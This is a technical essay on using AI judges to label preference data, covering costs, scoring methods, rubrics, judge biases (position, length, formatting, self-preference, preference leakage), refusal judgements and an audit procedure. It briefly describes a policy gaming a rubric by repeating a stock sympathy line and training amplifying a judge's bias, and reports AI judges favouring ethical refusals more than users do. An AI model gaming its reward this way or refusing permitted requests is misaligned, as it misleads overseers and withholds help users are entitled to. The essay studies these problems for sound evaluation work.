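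Combining human and AI labels did not improve results. A summarization policy beat the baseline 71% of the time when its reward model learned from both, compared with 74% when it learned from human labels alone, and people had no significant preference between the two policies. Lee and colleagues tried only one way of combining the labels and suggest others, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's outputs.

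The clearest advantage of AI labels is their lower cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate is for two passes over an 830-token prompt, each with 61 tokens of reasoning, at OpenAI's GPT-4 prices at the time. The human estimate is for reading 304 words at Google Cloud's rates for human labelling. Neither includes the work of setting up the labelling or training annotators. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent. At those prices, labelling each of HelpSteer3's 40,476 pairs once would cost at least $40,000 with human annotators and at most about $400 with a model.

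### Scoring replies during training

As training changes the policy, its replies become less like those the reward model learned from. Lee and colleagues therefore tested direct RLAIF, a variant with no reward model, in which the judge scores each reply as the policy produces it.

One way to score a reply is to ask the judge to rate it from 1 to 10, read the probability of each score and take the weighted average. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the average is 7.1. Converting the scale to run from −1 to 1 turns this into a reward of 0.36. The average can separate two replies that would both get a 7 if the judge had to name a single number.

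With the Extra-Small model as judge, people preferred the direct version's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. When Lee and colleagues instead used the same judge to label pairs and trained a reward model on those labels, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. People comparing summaries from the two methods chose the direct version's 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction for length. On helpful dialogue, the direct version beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

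This last result shows that a policy can improve using the judgements of a model no better than itself. The improvement in the main experiment therefore need not have come only from a large judge passing its ability on to a small policy, though some of it may have. More surprisingly, a judge whose pairwise labels matched people's only 62.7% of the time was still useful. This may be partly because random errors average out.

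Direct scoring requires running the judge on every reply throughout training. Lee and colleagues used the small judge to save computation, and they read the score without asking for an explanation first. An explanation would add a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model that writes a critique before scoring can need over 100 times the computation of an ordinary reward model. Their critique-writing model was somewhat more accurate, at 84.2% against 82.4% on RM-Bench, a public test of reward models. They recommend such models for small evaluations rather than for reinforcement learning.

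### Do later comparisons agree?

Lee and colleagues showed that a 2023 AI judge could match one set of human labels on short tasks. For dialogue, those labels came from Anthropic's loosely controlled 2022 dataset. On a fourth dataset, built from forum votes, they found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after correcting for length. They also used an AI judge to help choose the final version of every policy, including those trained on human labels. These limitations don't undermine the result, but they leave open how AI labels compare with expert ones.

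The most informative later test is less favourable to AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model and added preference pairs from public collections, filtered in different ways. The reward model's average score on public tests rose by 0.1 points when a group of language models filtered the pairs unaided, and by 2.3 points when people did. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added a further 0.9 points to the first result. Lee and colleagues had found examples mostly unhelpful, but they used the same examples for every pair, whereas these were matched to the pair being judged.

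Annotators in this experiment had a lot of help. In a second test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Notes on each pair, including a guideline for judging it, brought the score to 72.1. The highest score, 74.2, came from the full protocol, in which annotators also used search engines, code execution and AI assistants but remained responsible for the verdict. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for other reasons, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be real.

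Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets. Trained on the English part of HelpSteer3, it scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People labelled all of that data, although only the science and code questions required labellers with relevant expertise. Trained on two datasets that mix human and AI labels, the model scored 66.9% and 64.9%. But the datasets also differed in their prompts and replies, and the model scored only 68.6% when trained on an older dataset labelled entirely by people.

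*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaces the original labels in Anthropic's dataset with labels from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In a small human evaluation, the original labels produced the better model with DPO, while the probe's labels did so with IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two replies. The probe's labels beat random labels with both methods. This suggests that the human labels in this dataset are fairly easy to match, although the experiment did not test a prompted judge.

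These studies support Lee and colleagues when the alternative is ordinary crowd labels, but they favour human labels when annotators have detailed guidance and good tools. Both Liu, Zeng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured reward models on public tests, which emphasise correctness. Neither group had people compare policies trained on a current judge's labels with policies trained on expert labels, so there is even less evidence on tone.

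### Principles in place of a single instruction

In Google's procedure, one set of instructions defines "better" for every pair in a task. Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in 2022 for Constitutional AI, a method that uses a list of written principles called the constitution. In the first of the two stages Lambert describes, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one principle, such as whether it encourages violence, and rewrites the answer. After several rounds with different principles, developers train the model to imitate the final versions.

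The second stage produces the preference labels. The judge sees a prompt, two replies and a randomly chosen principle, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. Early versions compared the probabilities the judge gave to the answers "A" and "B", much as Lee and colleagues compared "1" and "2". Judges now more often write out their reasoning before choosing.

Written principles are easy to inspect, and a developer can change one and relabel the data cheaply. Less obviously, the number of principles on each topic determines how much that topic counts. Suppose a constitution has four principles. Three are about respect and favour the sympathetic reply A to the upset employee, while the fourth is about practical advice and favours reply B, with its list of tips. If one principle is drawn at random for each label, A wins 75% of the labels, which implies a score gap of 1.10. Adding two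 more principles about practical advice makes the split 50–50 and removes the gap, even though nobody decided that sympathy should count for less.

Anthropic's original experiment provides little evidence about whether AI labels can replace human ones. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model was trained on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues point out that the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of labels.

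### Scoring several replies and pairing them

UltraFeedback, released in 2023, was the first prominent preference dataset with AI-made labels, and Lambert credits it with starting the wide use of DPO. GPT-4 served as the judge. The basic method is to collect several replies to each prompt, have the judge score each one separately, and pair a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one.

*AIR* (2025), a study of what makes preference data effective, describes a modified version. For each prompt, it takes eight replies, four from the model in training and four from other models, drawn from a pool of 17. An open model with 70 or 72 billion parameters then scores each reply from 0 to 9. This takes eight calls to the judge, whereas comparing all 28 possible pairs in both orders would take 56.

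Pairing a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one also makes noise in the scores less likely to reverse the label. Suppose that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will put two replies in the wrong order about 24% of the time if they truly differ by one point, but only about 0.2% of the time if they differ by four. However, the policy then trains mostly on easy contrasts. Choosing extremes also selects for the judge's biases, because a judge that overrates lists will put many of them among its top-scoring replies.

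Researchers disagree about whether scoring each response separately works as well as comparing responses directly. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, uses comparisons despite their higher cost because they give more precise labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that separate scoring has worked better in other studies, but they used comparisons because they could not hold people and models to the same scale. Comparisons seem safer for judging tone, since two decent replies may both earn a 7.

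The accuracy of the model used as a judge limits the quality of the dataset. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 is 86.0% accurate on the RewardBench test, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. They also warn that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of labels made with its models, so a company should check the judge model's licence before labelling.

### Rubrics

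With a rubric, the developer breaks "better" into a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge checks a reply against every criterion, and a weighted sum gives the score. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to prompts whose answers no program can check. Here is a short one for the employee's request:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a draft email that the user could send | 5 | Yes | Yes |
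| Acknowledges that the incident was upsetting | 4 | Yes | No |
| Describes the incident without insulting the manager | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pitfall: treats the incident as too ordinary to matter | −2 | No | Yes |

Reply A scores 12 out of 12, and reply B scores 6. A developer can use these scores directly as rewards or just record that A is better. Unlike an ordinary preference label, the result shows why A won, and an auditor can dispute a single line of it.

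A language model usually writes the rubric, sometimes using a reference answer. One published prompt for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. Writing a new rubric for every prompt adds to the cost, so developers often adapt a general one for the subject.

According to Lambert, rubrics have brought meaningful improvements in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality, where an expert can list what a good answer must contain. The requirements for good tone are harder to list. For example, a policy can satisfy the second criterion above by opening every reply with the same sentence of sympathy, and its score will not fall unless someone has added this repetition to the rubric as a pitfall.

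### Pairs that need no judge

A developer can sometimes arrange for one reply to be better than another before anyone compares them. The simplest case is an instruction that a program can check, such as a requirement to answer in under 100 words. The model answers the prompt once as written and once with the limit removed. The developer stores both replies under the original prompt and labels the first as the chosen reply. A program then counts the words and discards any pair in which the first reply broke the limit or the second happened to obey it.

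Another method is to add errors to a good reply. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers built RM-Bench this way from GPT-4o's replies, sometimes changing only a single word, and people then checked the results. The original and altered replies have nearly the same style and length, so a reward model can tell them apart only by their content.

Preference pairs built without enough care can teach a model differences that the developer did not intend. In RewardBench's maths questions, according to Wang and colleagues, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could pass by recognising the box. Training on pairs like these can cause the same problem, because the policy learns from every consistent difference between the chosen and rejected replies.

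The cheapest method pairs a stronger model's reply with a weaker model's and always labels the stronger model's reply as better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of replies from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a set of 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same base with help from much stronger models, including GPT-4o. This is possible because preference training uses the difference between two replies, so the chosen reply need not be as good as what the model being trained can already write.

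Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, where a larger model is usually better, but a larger model isn't reliably kinder. For tone, a developer would do better to have one model write two replies of similar length, with an instruction to acknowledge the user's situation in only one of them. The label will always correctly identify the reply written with that instruction, but it won't show which reply a person would prefer. Someone who only wants to know how to rename a file may well prefer the reply written without it.

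## Checking AI-judged pairs for bias

The best-known evidence for AI judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that strong models matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched one another. Newer judges do about as well on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions used in that study. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on expert comparisons from MT-Bench. Agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51.

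Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between the two measures, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If people chose A and B equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain the rest, because the percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. If so, judges usually pick the reply people prefer when there is one, but often fail to recognise ties. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a similar pattern in one dataset, where an AI judge named a winner in 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed on one and in 76% of the pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite replies.

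An agreement figure also hides which way the errors lean, and errors that lean consistently do the most damage in training.

### Position

The order in which an AI judge reads two replies can affect which one it chooses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect is largest when the replies are similar in quality.

Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A value of 0.192 means that one position won 69% of the time. This measure can miss bias, because a judge that favours the first reply on some prompts and the second on others may score near zero. Counting how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped avoids this problem.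 The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of the harder pairs in JudgeBench.

Flips are much more common when the same model wrote both replies, as is usually the case in the pairs developers label. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six replies to each of 650 questions. When six models of very different ability wrote the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When a single model wrote all six, the figures were 25% and 44%. Some of these flips are random, since the judges ran at their default settings and might have changed their verdicts even if the order had stayed the same.

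Position bias also varies by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where Haiku's verdict changed with the order of the summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and showed no comparable preference for one position. A judge's score on a public test therefore poorly predicts its behaviour on a new task.

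Scoring replies one at a time does not fully remove order bias. The judge still reads a list of possible scores, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of that list shifted the results for six judges on four datasets. Shuffling the list and averaging the scores corrects for this.

Judging each pair in both orders lets the developer detect order bias and correct for it, either by averaging the two readings, as Lee and colleagues did, or by recording a tie when they conflict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried the second approach on 400 MT-Bench pairs, and it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. Adding a rubric and written reasoning increased the gain to 7.5 points, and the same combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points. Part of the improvement may come from recording more ties, since people had called many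 MT-Bench pairs ties. Dropping every conflicting pair is riskier because, with replies from a single policy, it could remove a quarter to nearly half of the data, and the lost pairs would be the close ones.

### Length and polish

Like people, AI judges favour longer replies, which is unsurprising because models learn from what people write and choose. For spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in AI judges.

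Results on length bias in written replies seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Even a judge that merely shared people's taste should show a higher correlation, so the measure may be insensitive. Soumik tested length more directly by expanding 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

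Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies, with a correlation of 0.0025 in one and a strong preference for padding in the other. The most likely explanation is that ordinary replies differ in many ways, so length rarely decides the verdict, while padded pairs differ in little besides length.

Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. The bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar gap with reward models.

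Length bias is a problem when labelling tone, because a sympathetic reply is often longer than a curt one. A judge that favours length will pick the sympathetic reply for the wrong reason, and it will also reward empty reassurance. Developers can detect the bias by pairing replies with padded versions of themselves. They can reduce it by generating replies of similar length and stripping the formatting before the judge sees them. Truncated answers are a useful control because they show whether the judge still penalises missing content. When Soumik cut some answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

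### The judge's own writing

AI judges may overrate their own replies for several reasons. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that they favour text that is easy for them to predict, as their own text usually is. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites work in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. A simpler explanation is that a model that has learned something false will repeat the error in its reply and then rate it as correct.

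In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge and the task. On an older set of general questions, *UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90% and others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

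Much of what researchers have called self-preference may really be confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's own reply was the worse of two and measured the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. They then replaced that reply with another model's equally poor one. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

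excess = P(judge votes for its own poor reply) − P(judge votes for another model's poor reply)

On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior replies with a probability of 39.1%, but the excess was only 6.8 points. About half of the results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost statistical significance after the correction. The correction also reversed the trend with size among Qwen 2.5 models. The raw figure fell from 49.8% for the smallest model to 22.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version, while the excess rose from about zero to 11.9 points. Small judges have higher raw figures because they mostly guess, but larger judges, which guess less, show more real self-preference.

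The label is wrong in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge reacts to knowing who wrote a reply, hiding the author should help. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models score selections rather than written text, so style could not reveal who had made them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true. Knowing the author did not explain the bias in the medical study, so hiding names is not enough for written text, and a judge from another model family is safer.

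### Preference leakage

Changing the judge helps only if the new judge is unrelated to the model that wrote the training data. Developers often train a student model on replies written by a stronger one, and the student picks up some of the stronger model's habits. If the stronger model or a relative then judges the student, it may favor replies that show those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model, one can be built by further training the other or by training on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

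Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write a set of replies. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. Both were base models with no earlier training as assistants, which reduced the risk that they had already picked up another model's style. The trained models then answered questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judged the answers against each other.

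For two large models i and j, let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

AVG(i, j) = ( WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ) / 2

AVG(i, j) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to the student of i. Each fraction is the percentage by which a judge rates its own student above that average. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, both students average 50%, both fractions are 0.2, and the score is 20%. The score would be zero if the judges agreed exactly.

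With Mistral students, the score averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the averages for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. The scores near zero show that GPT-4o and Llama agreed about each other's students, but they don't rule out bias, because the judges would also agree if both had the same wrong preference.

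Leakage weakened as the relationship became more distant. These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training replies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depends on how the student learns. The 23.6% comes from students that imitated the large models' replies. When the large models supplied only preference labels, which Li and colleagues used for one round of DPO, the score was 5.2%. A developer who uses a model only to judge replies, not to write them, therefore faces a smaller but not negligible problem. Mixing in other data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, and there was no safe threshold.

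Leakage is hard to detect by asking the judge, because judges can't reliably identify their own students' replies. When asked whether a reply came from their own student, the three judges were right 41–53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier could tell which of the three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Developers also rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on, so outsiders often can't tell which models are related to a judge. Leakage was greater on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, which suggests that labels for tone are especially prone to it.

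Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies to remove traces of style before judging. This cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, they measured how much more often the judge's errors favoured its student than the rival. This figure was 17.8, and neither warning the judge about the bias nor paraphrasing reduced it. Adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

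### Refusals, and which side is right

AI judges and users also disagree about refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 single-turn comparisons that users had already judged on Chatbot Arena. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or rules, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as having no current data.

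| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal wins | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal loses | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Technical refusal wins | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusal loses | 46% | 59% | 66% |

The remaining verdicts are ties, which users chose far more often than the judges did, so the raw win rates exaggerate the gap. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. For technical refusals, the figures were 26%, 31% and 27%. The disagreement is therefore specific to ethical refusals. Pasch suggests that safety training led the judges to favor ethical refusals, but did not test this.

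The judges do not prefer refusals to answers. Even with GPT-4o, ethical refusals lost more often than they won. In *Diverging Preferences*, when annotators disagreed about a pair with one compliant reply and one refusal, an AI judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Pasch declines to say whose view is correct. One argument for the users' view is that their dislike of refusals affects their behavior. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations in which the same model happened to refuse or answer nearly identical prompts. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. However, a user leaving doesn't show that the model should have answered, since someone who wanted help with a crime would also leave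 after a refusal.

Users' ratings are a weak guide to whether a refusal was justified. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

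It seems best to treat whether to refuse and how a refusal should sound as separate questions. Whether to refuse can affect people outside the conversation, so a written policy should settle it, with trained people applying the policy to disputed cases. The user is the better authority on how a refusal should sound, and AI judges do poorly here. When both replies refused, the judge in *Diverging Preferences* chose the one that criticised the user's request or values 65% of the time and the other 25%. By contrast, a simple explanation raised users' satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. For tone labels, a developer should compare refusals with refusals and answers with answers. Otherwise, a label meant to record warmth will partly record whether the model should have complied.

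### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

Repeating a judgement tests an AI judge's stability without human labels, but a biased judge can be very stable. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, the highest of any judge they checked for this, and also the worst position bias.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models each score 300 replies three times on a 100-point scale. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine people's scores, at 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, and at 0.16 and 0.13 on writing tasks. Llama overrated replies by 23 points on average, and Qwen by 9.5. Consistent scores are therefore not evidence that a judge is accurate, though the size of the gap may not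 carry over to better models, because these judges are small and old and the replies came from a tiny version of GPT-2.

Feng and colleagues use a stricter kind of consistency. A judge should reach the same verdict whichever reply comes first, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Each violation means at least one verdict is wrong, so inconsistency sets a minimum on the number of errors. Across 13 models, inconsistency was also closely correlated with the error rate on questions with known answers. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, since one that always picked the longer reply would pass both tests.

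Consistency checks can therefore rule out a judge, but passing them isn't enough to approve one. Feng and colleagues also found that a judge becomes more consistent, with little extra computation, when it writes one rubric per question and applies it to every pair of replies to that question. This reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16%.

Human verdicts also conflicted across the two orders, 33% of the time on the pairs from a single model, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is unfair to people because Feng and colleagues gave each order to different annotators, so the human figure includes ordinary differences of opinion.

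### Many rounds against one judge

A small bias can grow when a developer trains a policy, has the same judge label its new replies and trains again. If each round starts from the previous policy and penalises drift only from there, the optimal policy multiplies a reply's odds by e^(score advantage/β) each round, where β is the drift penalty's weight. Suppose the judge gives longer replies an undeserved advantage of 0.2, β is 0.5, and the policy initially writes the longer version half the time. That share rises to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Ten such rounds have the same effect as one round with β at 0.05.

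Real training won't follow this arithmetic exactly, since no round reaches its optimum and the judge's bias may change as the replies do. The bias could also decide more of the labels as the policy improves, because poor replies disappear and the remaining pairs become closer in quality. Feng and colleagues found verdicts least stable on close pairs. Neither they nor Li and colleagues trained a policy through repeated rounds, so it is uncertain how fast this happens in practice.

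The training judge's scores can't be used to detect the problem, because they will rise whether or not the replies improve. A developer needs a second judge from an unrelated model family that never supplies training labels, and new human labels every few rounds. If the policy keeps improving according to the first judge but not according to the second judge or the human labelers, further training is probably teaching it the first judge's preferences.

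### Do panels of judges help?

The usual remedy for one judge's bias is to let several models vote, but this helps less if the models make similar errors, as they may when they learn from similar data. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If half of each judge's errors instead fall on pairs that all three get wrong, the majority is right only about 87% of the time, and adding more judges with the same shared errors could not raise that above 90%.

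Combining AI judges into a panel has produced only small measured gains in consistency. Feng and colleagues combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model. On close pairs, 24.5% of the panel's verdicts depended on the order of the responses, against 25.0% for its best member. A panel of weaker models improved from 41.5% to 40.0%, still far worse than one strong judge. Having copies of a model debate before voting usually made the verdicts less consistent. These figures measure consistency, so the gain in accuracy could be larger or smaller.

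The evidence for shared errors is strong in some areas. Soumik found a marked preference for markdown in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a vote among them would repeat that preference. Pasch's two judges came from different companies and were both more lenient than users towards ethical refusals. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, well above their correlation with people. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that different brand names don't guarantee independence, citing evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves.

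Panels should work better against biases that differ between judges. If one judge favours its own student model, two unrelated judges can outvote it. In Soumik's tests, some judges preferred longer answers and others shorter ones, so these biases could partly cancel. A developer can check whether two judges share errors by counting how often both are wrong on the same human-labelled pair. If each is wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, the second judge adds little.

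### An audit in four steps

The cheap tests come first, and each should use pairs from the policy in training, since public benchmarks can give a misleading picture.

To check for **position bias**, the developer runs about 1,000 pairs in both orders and records how many verdicts flip and which position they favour. This costs less than $20 at Lambert's price of under a cent per label. Flips are noise if they split evenly between the positions and bias if they favour one. Norman and colleagues advise checking that the first position's share of wins is within 0.10 of one half before trusting a very stable judge. This limit is lenient because it lets one position win almost 60% of the time.

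To check for length bias, the developer takes the pairs whose replies differ by less than about 10% in length and checks whether the judge prefers, as often as in the full set, the reply with more of the quality being studied, such as warmth. The developer also tests the judge on a hundred padded replies and a hundred with altered formatting to see how it behaves when the content is the same. A few replies with essential content removed serve as the control.

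**A second judge from a different model family** can relabel the same pairs. It should have no known link to the first judge, the policy or any model whose replies the policy learned from. The developer should check whether the judges' disagreements follow a pattern, such as each judge favouring the model related to it. Agreement reveals less about bias, since both judges may share the same preference.

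Comparing the AI labels with a human-labelled sample is the only step that can expose errors the models share. It matters most for tone, because AI judges are weak at noticing when a response dismisses someone's emotions. Annotators should work without seeing the AI labels. With 400 randomly chosen pairs and agreement near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If only 50 of those pairs involve a refusal, the margin for refusals is about 11 points, so rare but important cases need extra pairs. Having three annotators label each of the 400 pairs would cost from about $1,200 to more than $12,000 at Lambert's prices.

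The developer should report kappa as well as percentage agreement, count ties the same way in both, and break the results down by length, formatting and refusal. Human labels also favour longer responses, so part of the sample should be pairs of responses with similar lengths. If the judge's errors are consistently in one direction, the developer can use the same sample to correct for them statistically. If the judge often errs on the quality the labels are meant to capture, the developer needs a different judge or human labels for the affected prompts.

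## Defining warmth and dismissiveness for raters

Human labels can reveal an AI judge's errors about tone only if annotators understand the rating form the same way. People use "warm" and "dismissive" loosely. One annotator may call a reply warm because it opens with sympathy, and another because it solved the problem. A developer has to replace each word with a question narrow enough that both annotators judge the same thing.

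### Warmth as inferred intent

The stereotype content model from social psychology is a starting point for defining warmth. In this model, people judge others on two main dimensions. Warmth is whether someone means to help or to harm, and competence is ability or skill. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) gives friends and threats as examples of high and low warmth, and professionals and leaders as examples of high competence. People can judge someone high on one dimension and low on the other, as when a patient finds one doctor kind but careless and another brusque but excellent.

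Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define a model as warm to the degree that its replies lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Because the definition concerns what users infer, a rater can apply it without deciding whether the model has intentions.

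Even among people, the writer's feelings are a poor guide to how a message comes across. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people comfort an AI that played someone in trouble. Two questionnaire measures of the participants' empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathically they wrote. GPT-4o scored the messages, so the exact figure depends on one judge, but the result supports rating the text rather than what the writer feels.

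Because a reply can show signs of trustworthiness and still be false, the definition allows a warm reply to be wrong. A rating form therefore needs a separate question about correctness. Cheng and colleagues found competence hard to isolate in text because their scores for it mostly followed the topic of the prompt, so they measured social status, which is closely related. A developer can take the easier option of asking whether the answer is right.

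The way Ibrahim and colleagues produced warm text also doesn't fully match the definition. They had GPT-4o rewrite replies in a warmer style, which they describe as using expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validation. These features usually suggest friendly intent, and people did rate replies from models trained on the rewrites as warmer. But a chatbot that writes "we'll get through this" to a grieving stranger may seem insincere, so raters shouldn't simply count such features.

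### Four existing rating schemes

Developers can take some of their questions from existing rating schemes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares four schemes for rating replies to someone who has shared a personal problem. Together, the schemes contain 21 questions.

| Scheme | Conversations it comes with | Scale | What raters judge |
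|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Pairs of crowd workers discussing an emotional situation | 1–5 | Understanding of the person's feelings; relevance; fluency |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | None, weak or strong | Warmth, compassion or concern; attempts to explore the person's experience; understanding of that experience |
| Perceived Empathy | Single written replies to a spoken account of a personal situation | 1–7 | Whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support; practical advice; the responder's effort |
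| Lend an Ear | Live chats in which a person comforts an AI playing a troubled colleague | 1–5 | Validating emotions; encouraging elaboration; paraphrasing to show understanding; unsolicited advice; shifting the focus to oneself; dismissing emotions |

Lend an Ear is the only one of the four with a question about dismissing emotions. On the other three, a rater who notices a dismissive remark can only lower the scores for understanding or support, so a dismissive reply looks the same in the data as a neutral one.

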